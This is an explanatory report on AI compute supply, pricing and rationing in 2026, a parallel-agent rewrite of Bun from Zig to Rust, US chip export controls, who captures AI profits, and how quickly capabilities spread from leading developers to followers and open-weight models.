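Those who expect it to work point out that ordinary training already does something similar. Each group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates a change to the weights, called a gradient, and the software averages the results:

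w′ = w − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n,

where w is the current weights, g₁ to gₙ are the gradients and η sets the size of the step. If the batches are equal in size, the outcome is the same as if one machine had processed all the text. Large training runs also tolerate copies that are slightly out of date. On this view, instances in use would not have to train themselves. Each would send a few kilobytes of text about anything new or difficult to a central cluster, which would train on it and distribute an update every hour or so. There would be little to send, since an instance that has searched part of a problem without success can report that in a sentence.

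Sceptics reply that averaging works because the copies start from identical weights, are updated in small steps and train on similar data. If two copies train for weeks on unrelated tasks, their weights diverge, and averaging them may preserve neither skill. Training on a new task also tends to make a model worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. And a company might prefer specialised models, say one for DNA sequences and another for programming, and an update for one would be useless to the other. The first group answers that updates could still spread within each family of specialised models, and that developers have ways to reduce forgetting.

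Central training on pooled reports is more plausible than merging models that have drifted apart, because it resembles what developers already do and most of the objections concern merging. The claim that it could happen every hour is harder to support, because every update needs training compute and testing, and a mistake in one would reach all the instances at once.

Sharing findings as text takes fewer resources than retraining the model. One instance writes down what it found, and the others read the note when they start. A note of 2,000 tokens takes up that much of each reader's context every time.

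### Parallel agents in practice

A large software project in May 2026 relied on this kind of sharing. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications, and its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. With about 50 automated workflows, the translation took 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it, so he isn't a neutral source.

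Before the translation began, Claude wrote a guide for converting Zig patterns to Rust and a table recording how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and all the instances worked from these. At first the agents interfered with each other's work. Within about two minutes, one had set aside uncommitted changes, another had restored them, and the files were then reset. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that did this. A separate copy of the project for every agent would have filled the disk, so he made four copies and assigned 16 agents to each. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

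Two other instances reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The project's existing tests, which included around a million individual checks, did not depend on the programming language, so they could also test the Rust version.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating the code took about two days and fixing about 1,600 compilation errors took roughly another 12 hours. Most of the rest of the 11 days was spent making the program work and pass its tests. If more agents had translated the files instantly but the later stages had taken just as long, the project would still have taken about nine days. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in the installed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which confirms that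 Claude Code uses the new version of Bun but doesn't show how many faults remain.

The Bun translation was unusually well suited to parallel work. Agents could translate the 1,448 Zig files separately, the old program defined what the new one should do, and a thorough set of tests already existed. Nobody ran a single agent on the same job for comparison.

Evidence from a wider range of software is less impressive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The study covers AI assistance in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of running many agents. Amdahl's law could explain the gap between coding activity and releases. If coding had made up about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything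 else unchanged would raise releases by 30 per cent. Code review is probably part of the remaining work, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The calculation is rough, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and some of the additional code may have been of little use.

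## How much compute there is, who has it and how it is rationed

Whether a developer can run a hundred attempts at each task, or 64 agents on one program, depends on how many chips it can get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were operating, because a chip needs a server, a building and a power supply before it can run. If installation takes one quarter after the sale, about 16 million were operating; if it takes two, about 12 million were. The delay matters this much because the stock roughly tripled in 2025, with buyers acquiring two-fifths of the year-end total in the last six months.

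### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
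| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that were probably operating. The rest likely went to smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and systems that recommend products, generate video or control robots.

Epoch AI bases its figure for OpenAI on the electrical capacity of the company's data centres, which OpenAI disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It converts that capacity into a number of chips using the specifications of the chip models OpenAI probably had. By its estimates, each H100-equivalent took about 1.9 kilowatts in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025, so OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled each year while its electrical capacity tripled. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are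 less certain because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI laboratories and other work.

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half for inference for its users. In 2024, research and development took the larger share. A developer short of capacity can move chips from research to customers, but this delays its next model.

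OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which mainly rents out AI chips. Google owned the most compute in 2025, roughly 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million, more than OpenAI rented, but its AI laboratory probably had less than OpenAI because Meta used so much to recommend posts and advertisements.

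Some compute doesn't fit cleanly into either count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI gets a share of the revenue without controlling the chips. Epoch AI estimates that including these chips would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total.

A developer can expand faster by renting compute than by building its own, and it sometimes rents from a competitor. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. According to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were due to reach $3.1 billion a month in December, and the agreement allows cancellation on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Even Google, the largest owner of compute, pays SpaceX $920 million a month.

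### Why the leaders cannot outgrow the total for long

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew threefold, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster than OpenAI's. They could do this because they started with a small part of the total. Epoch AI illustrates the limit by supposing that the two companies have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and that both growth rates continue. After t years their share is

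s = 0.2 × (4/3)ᵗ.

That comes to 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. It would exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible, before the end of the sixth year. If four or five developers grew this fast, together they would reach that limit sooner.

From then on, the leading developers could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that growing fourfold a year would then require AI capital spending to more than double annually, even as chips improve. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then merely doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030. Only an economy already growing dramatically faster because of AI could afford that.

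The illustration is based on two or three years of data, and Epoch AI does not treat it as an established trend. Even if growth slowed, compute would still increase, because a developer with a constant budget adds chips every year and each new generation does more for the same money.

### From the wafer to the power supply

AI chips are made from silicon wafers in fabrication plants, or fabs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that a new fab takes two to three years to build and that TSMC's most advanced fabs were already running at full capacity in spring 2026.

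AI companies have partly avoided that wait by taking over capacity that used to make other products. *Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo) cites a March 2026 analysis in which SemiAnalysis identified wafers from N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, as the binding constraint on AI growth. AI chips used 9 per cent of N3 output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis projected 60 per cent for 2026 and 90 per cent for 2027. If N3 output stayed fixed, AI's supply could grow almost sevenfold in 2026 but only by half in 2027. After that, only the remaining 10 per cent of output could be shifted to AI chips.

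The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that holds the weights and KV caches. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. By spring 2026 they had sold most of that year's supply, and Hindustan Times reports that analysts expected demand to exceed supply for at least three more years. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim said that memory makers wanted to expand but lacked clean-room space, and that the few companies able to build it had full order books.

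Packaging, the next step, joins the processor and its memory on a common base. It was a well-known bottleneck in 2023. Manufacturers can generally add packaging lines faster than they can build fabs, and in 2026 people complained mostly about shortages of wafers and memory.

Installing finished chips is the quickest step. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that customers could use hardware about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. These times assume that a building with electricity is ready. The chief executive of Vultr, another cloud company, named slow data-centre construction and long hardware lead times among the main bottlenecks and said customers had already claimed the power available through 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Companies that generate their own power need gas turbines, and Heim points out that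 turbine makers had seen no growth for a decade before AI companies placed huge orders. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025.

Sources disagreed about which step was delaying the others. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told the Hindustan Times that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. If he was right, power was not limiting the industry as a whole in spring 2026, though it could still limit a company like Vultr that had no site ready.

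Part of the problem is that suppliers have invested much less than their customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle tripled their combined capital spending between 2024 and 2026, to more than $750 billion. Around 50 of the largest makers of chips, servers and cooling equipment raised theirs by only half and planned to spend less than a third as much as those five companies. TSMC's spending rose 34 per cent in 2026, to about $55 billion, but fell from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third. Suppliers have reason to be careful. Heim remarks that a chip maker whose factory runs at less than 80 per cent of capacity goes bankrupt, so TSMC will not build a hundred times more just because a customer asks.

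Over a few months, the total supply of compute is nearly fixed, so one company can get more only if another gets less. Over a year or so, data-centre owners can install the chips already in production. New fabs add to the supply after two or three years. JPMorgan forecast in June that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Newer chips are also usually faster. In the long run, companies can expand the supply by spending more, but this takes longer than in most of the software business.

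### Quotas and prices in spring 2026

When supply is fixed and demand rises, sellers can raise prices, limit how much each customer gets, or let the service become slow and unreliable, and all three happened in early 2026.

The price of renting a Blackwell chip, then Nvidia's newest generation, rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to The Decoder. Rents had fallen earlier in the first quarter, as *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports, so part of the increase was a recovery. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 per cent in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year contracts. Longer contracts also ration compute, because they exclude customers who can afford the hourly price but can't commit to paying it for years.

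AI developers limited their customers' use instead of raising prices. In late March Anthropic began counting use at peak hours more heavily against subscribers' limits, and some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limit in 20 minutes. It also temporarily doubled the limits at quiet times. GitHub added limits to its programming assistant on 10 April and stopped accepting new subscribers ten days later.

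The shortage showed up partly as service failures. Anthropic's API was available 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which amounts to almost 23 hours of interruptions. At the 99.99 per cent that large cloud companies usually achieve, there would have been 13 minutes.

In April, OpenAI closed the app and website of Sora, its video generator, partly to free chips for programming and business tools. Traffic on its API had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March. At that rate, it would grow ninefold in a year.

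Heim gives two reasons for the quotas. First, flat subscriptions worked for earlier internet services because a heavy user cost hardly more than a light one, but someone who uses an AI model ten times as much costs its provider about ten times as much. Second, AI companies preferred, for the time being, to give everybody some access instead of raising prices. A quota therefore shows that demand exceeds capacity at the price the company has chosen. At a higher price, some customers would have left and the quota might have been unnecessary.

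Since another user costs little on a half-empty rack, a provider also gains by persuading people to move their work to quieter hours.

### Supply growing 3.4 times a year, demand near 10

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower-growing of the two eventually limits how many tokens the hardware can generate with a given model, so that number also grows about 3.4-fold a year. Meanwhile, the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has one analyst's total for all providers.

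The demand figures count tokens that chips actually processed, so the comparison does not necessarily predict a severe shortage. If use grew tenfold while hardware grew 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of about three came from somewhere else, such as smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle. The tenfold rise is evidence that demand was strong and that supply kept up.

Epoch AI doesn't know whether large or small models account for the growth, or how much longer the texts have become. It also notes that providers changed their prices during the period, which affects how much people use the models. More efficient models have opposing effects, since they attract new uses but also let customers move existing work to cheaper models.

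Epoch AI also estimated what demand would be if other programmers used AI as heavily as those at large technology companies. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day each. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If 47 per cent of all software engineers used AI at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The upper figure assumes they all spend the full $300 a day, so it measures possible demand rather than present use.

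Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could generate 6 billion tokens per second with contexts of 25,000 input tokens. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in five months to about three years. With contexts of 128,000 input tokens, the racks could generate only 500 million tokens per second, and the upper estimate of demand is already eight times that. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is most likely for agents with long contexts. It does not expect everyday users to lose the abilities they have, because a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

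### From rising rents to unsold servers

In late October 2026 compute still looked scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that show rents rising since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the H100, although owners normally expect chips to lose value as they age. *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* (Ko, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius expected to sell all the capacity it would bring into service in 2027, but Nebius rents out chips and so has an interest in saying this.

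How scarce compute looked depended on which price was used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed deals in mid-October, at $2.74, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The advertised price was 29 per cent higher, a gap nearly as large as the H100's whole price increase since January, so anyone who compared an advertised price with an earlier transaction price could wrongly infer a shortage.

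By the end of November, rents for AI chips had turned downward. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes what SemiAnalysis told its clients that week. SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic did not plan to renew its lease on some 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. Rents for the B300 had fallen 24 per cent since mid-October, and those for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16 and 9 per cent since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

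Even after the fall, H200 and B200 rents were still about double their January levels, if the fall started from the levels reported in October. Neither company had confirmed that the H200 lease would end. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research saw no price collapse. They thought SpaceX had just brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

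According to ITHome, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for large clusters with the fast connections that training needs. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but it is plausible because a large training run needs its chips in one place, while a hundred scattered groups of 500 chips can serve customers as well as one group of 50,000.

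Two changes in supply also help to explain the fall. First, Nvidia reported that its sales to data centres had more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Buyers also expected many new chips in 2027, which makes it risky to hold older ones idle in the hope of a better price. Second, a new American export rule made it harder for data centres in Southeast Asia to keep their Chinese customers. If those data centres offer their chips to customers elsewhere, the supply available outside China increases.

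### Restriction by choice

Some limits on access exist for safety reasons and would remain even if chips were plentiful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI did this because it judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

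In the terms used earlier, access to these features is withheld, while access to Claude at a busy hour is limited. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the restriction changes with load. A capacity quota loosens at night and customers can often pay to get past it, whereas a safety restriction applies at all hours and customers need approval, whatever they offer to pay.

Other cases involve both scarcity and choice. Anthropic stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using its flat-rate subscriptions. Those tools used scarce compute, but the company was also choosing which customers should get a subsidised price. OpenAI also chose to close Sora, though it might not have done so if it had more chips. A developer can also give one reason when it has another, and outsiders seldom have the load data to check.

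### Export controls

Governments can restrict access to chips more effectively than access to published weights, because a chip is an object that has to cross a border. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But chip buyers usually want the calculations, which can be done anywhere and delivered over a network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies that could not buy the best chips in China could apparently rent time on them abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

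The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule against this in November 2026. BIS (2026) stated that its purpose was to stop companies from getting around the existing controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions, which took effect on 19 November:

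- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on peak speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.
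- Data centres that operate as one system count as one, so an owner cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between linked sites.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, with an exception for American companies.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except between approved companies. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It also requires exporters to find out who a data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the data centre refuses to tell an exporter, BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

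BIS says much of this was already illegal. A 2023 rule prohibited unlicensed exports of chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads that phrase to cover a data centre abroad whose main user is Chinese. It has invited companies that understood the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about what was already illegal are contestable.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which included a control on exporting certain model weights. The government had never enforced it.

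The United States had meanwhile relaxed one restriction on direct sales. From January 2026, BIS decided case by case whether to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older chip. The conditions reflected the idea that chips sold to one country leave fewer for another. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and China and Macau could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped for use in the United States. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped without giving a reason.

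China was also keeping chips out. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its technology companies to buy Chinese processors, had not yet let them into the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips had about as much computing power as SpaceXAI's stock at the end of 2025.

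The two governments have separated the Chinese market from the rest, and prices differ widely between them. In October, a B300 rack that cost about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which relays a Financial Times report. Chinese companies expected to get up to 3.5 million domestically designed chips in 2026, but wanted far more than 5 million. They also bought over a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards, which are mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies, verbally, that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. It has neither confirmed nor denied this.

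Export controls on chips can free capacity for other users, whereas a developer that keeps its weights secret excludes people without giving anyone else more capacity. If a government keeps a Chinese company from renting 10,000 chips, somebody else can use them. The controls raise prices in China and can lower them elsewhere, which fits what happened to rents in November. But some of the displaced capacity may stay idle. One company in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

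### Who earns the profit

Romer argued that the owner of a nonrival design profits only by excluding others. Garicano and Saa-Requejo apply similar reasoning to AI. Developers buy from suppliers that face little competition and sell to customers who can change providers by editing a setting. Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. In May 2026, MiniMax's M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have to spend what they earn on the next training run, because the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4-fold a year and any developer that stops training new models falls behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to the experience of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner. EMI put its revenue into staying ahead of imitators and needed a rescue by 1980. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the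 profit from AI to go to TSMC, the three memory makers and Nvidia, and to companies that reorganise their work well enough to make use of AI.

Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, reached a similar view in August 2026. He argues that because AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, their value goes to whatever else is scarce and needed to use them on a large scale. That now means chips and data centres, and over time he expects it to include proprietary data and close customer relationships.

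Reported profits in 2026 fit the argument. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, 56 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic told investors to expect a second-quarter operating profit of about $559 million, 5 per cent of its expected revenue of $10.9 billion, and a return to losses later in the year. Net income and operating profit are different measures, and a young company growing this fast might have low profits for other reasons. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in one quarter, so customers were evidently not treating its models as interchangeable with cheaper ones.

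Garicano and Saa-Requejo's account of who benefits from the shortage also has a difficulty. They observe that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of charging as much as buyers would pay, in order to enlarge the market and earn more later. But if the contract price is far below what a chip is worth, some of the profit from scarcity goes to whoever holds the contract, such as a developer or cloud company that secured chips early but makes no hardware.

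The suppliers' advantage may not last. Catalini points out that hardware bottlenecks are physical and visible, so high prices attract investment in new capacity, and customers have begun designing their own chips. He compares AI developers to the American railways. Investors overbuilt so heavily that the panic of 1893 put more than 100 railways into receivership. The tracks stayed in use, and most of the benefit went to landowners, manufacturers and shippers. If the AI industry overbuilds too, cloud companies that borrowed to buy chips would suffer first, then chip makers as orders fell, while users would get cheap compute.

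Competition could reduce Nvidia's profits years before it reduces TSMC's. Amazon's and Google's own chips already compete with Nvidia's, but TSMC fabricates those too, and they need the same kinds of memory. Musk has announced his own chip plant, the "Terafab", but it is unlikely to start production before 2028, and the machines it needs are also in short supply.

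## How a capability spreads from its first developer to others

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls every year, so a company that cannot afford the newest chips can eventually train a model as good as an earlier leading model. It can do this sooner by starting from published weights or by training on another model's answers. Getting the model's best performance may still take a lot of computation, and an organisation may need years to change how it works enough to benefit.

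### The access effect and the performance effect

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what such falls in cost do for developers with large and small budgets. A developer spends i dollars on chip time, which buys b operations, and training turns those operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test:

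b = fₕ(i),

p = fₐ(b) = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Cheaper chips improve fₕ, and better algorithms improve fₐ. The model assumes that the developer has enough data and knows how to manage a large training run.

The computation that machine-learning chips deliver per dollar has doubled about every two years, a 1.4-fold gain a year. Better image-classification algorithms halved the computation required every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction a year. Together these would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold that the ImageNet prices imply. Training costs for language models fell similarly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

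Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys better performance. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which derived them for data. A method that learns more from each example works like a larger dataset, so a developer with d examples now does as well as one with a larger number, m(d), did before. Because more data always helps in the 2020 model, everyone's performance rises, and everyone can reach their old level with fewer examples.

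DeepSeek's models are an example of the performance effect. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V3.2 a year later with 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 27 per cent more. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, V3 scores 133 and V3.2 scores 146. Some of the gain probably came from V3.2's longer reasoning, which takes more compute for each answer.

### Why leaders can stay ahead

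Tucker and colleagues examined the idea that better methods would reduce the advantage of large AI companies, and found it only partly correct. Better methods help the large companies too. If everyone has the same methods and keeps the same resources, the ranking of developers doesn't change, and the ranking matters most in a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales. Large companies may even gain more from the same improvement. An algorithm that increases use of a service by 5 per cent is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand.

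Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and an ability that appears once performance passes some level. The large developer reaches that level first. As chips and algorithms improve further, the medium-sized company reaches it, and eventually the individual does too. By then the large developer has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can afford.

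Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the same pattern. If past trends continue, about 30 "notable" models (mainly those that are highly cited or set a new record) would have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But only 11 new models in 2030 would have used at least a tenth as much compute as that year's largest. The forecast counts models by compute rather than ability. As algorithms improve, models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP will be able to do what once took that much, so the forecast probably understates how widely today's abilities will spread.

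A leader loses its advantage if there is a limit to how good a model can usefully be. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Near such a limit, cheaper training barely helps the leader but still helps everyone behind it. The leader may still keep its customers, for instance by building the model into software they already use. Small improvements near the limit can also be valuable. Tucker and colleagues mention Alipay's Smile to Pay, which depends on very accurate face recognition. And when a model is valuable because it beats a competitor's, as for the trading firm discussed earlier, a slight lead can be enough.

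Secrecy helps the leading developer. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone learns of a better algorithm at the same time, then drop the assumption. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them, or another developer works them out independently. Some leading companies also design their own chips, which their teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers can.

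### Calculating the lag

Suppose that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor g each year, and that a follower has 1/r of the leader's budget. The follower can afford to train today's leading model once its cost has fallen by a factor r. That takes L years, where gᴸ = r, so

L = ln r / ln g.

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 4.2 years behind if costs fall threefold a year and 2.6 years behind if they fall sixfold. Private algorithms also add to the lag. If they make the leader's training three times as efficient, the effective budget ratio rises from 100 to 300, which adds about seven months if costs fall sixfold a year.

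Spending on leading training runs has also grown, by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If the follower's budget grows that fast too, the follower can afford today's leading model sooner, after ln r / ln(2.4g) years, which is 1.7 years for r = 100 and g = 6. If the follower's budget stays flat while the leader's grows, the follower waits about six months longer for each year's leading model than for the previous year's.

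Estimates of g differ widely. The ImageNet and GPT-3 prices suggest a value between three and four, including the effect of cheaper chips. Epoch AI compared the scores of leading models with the compute used to train them, and calculated that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. That figure excludes changes in chip prices. If the calculation chips provide per dollar also doubles every two years, the cost falls about 8.5-fold a year. Some informal estimates are far higher, at around 60-fold a year for developers catching up to an existing capability.

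The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. A follower's model may need little training compute because its developer learned from the leader's publications or trained on answers from the leader's model. An estimate that includes such models counts this help as better algorithms. Developers of reasoning models can also reach a given level of performance with less training compute by using more compute per answer. An estimate based only on training compute then overstates the improvement for anyone who pays to run the model.

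The formula also works in reverse. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's measure. At g = 6 this implies

r = 6^(4/12) ≈ 1.8,

so the followers would need more than half of the leaders' training compute. Either the two groups are much closer in resources than people usually assume, or followers get help that the model leaves out.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that Moonshot had outside help in developing Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index and took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later, scores 148 and took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 16 months at g = 6. At g = 60 it gives seven months, which is much closer to the actual gap, but a g that high may already include the effect of outside help.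 Published research, other developers' open weights and distillation could all have contributed, and the comparison cannot show how much each did.

A single pair of models is weak evidence, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Training compute is also an unreliable guide to performance. By another speculative estimate, xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times the compute used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores only 147.

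People who only want to use a model don't have to train one, so for them the lag ends when somebody publishes a good enough model, however small their own budget.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI based its four-month estimate on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

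Five per cent is a lenient standard. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the leaders would need about seven months to gain 8 points. On this index, the lag is therefore four, six or seven months, depending on the definition.

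All of these estimated lags may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. It also cannot include models that the leading companies have not released. A lag measured from the release date leaves out the time the developer had the model before releasing it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 using both public and private tests. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and it ran the model on its own servers so that problems with an outside host could not lower the scores.

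Some of CAISI's tests were too easy to show a difference. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent. An average over many easy tests would make the lag look smaller than it is for difficult work.

The lag also varies by type of ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall and to Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyber ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

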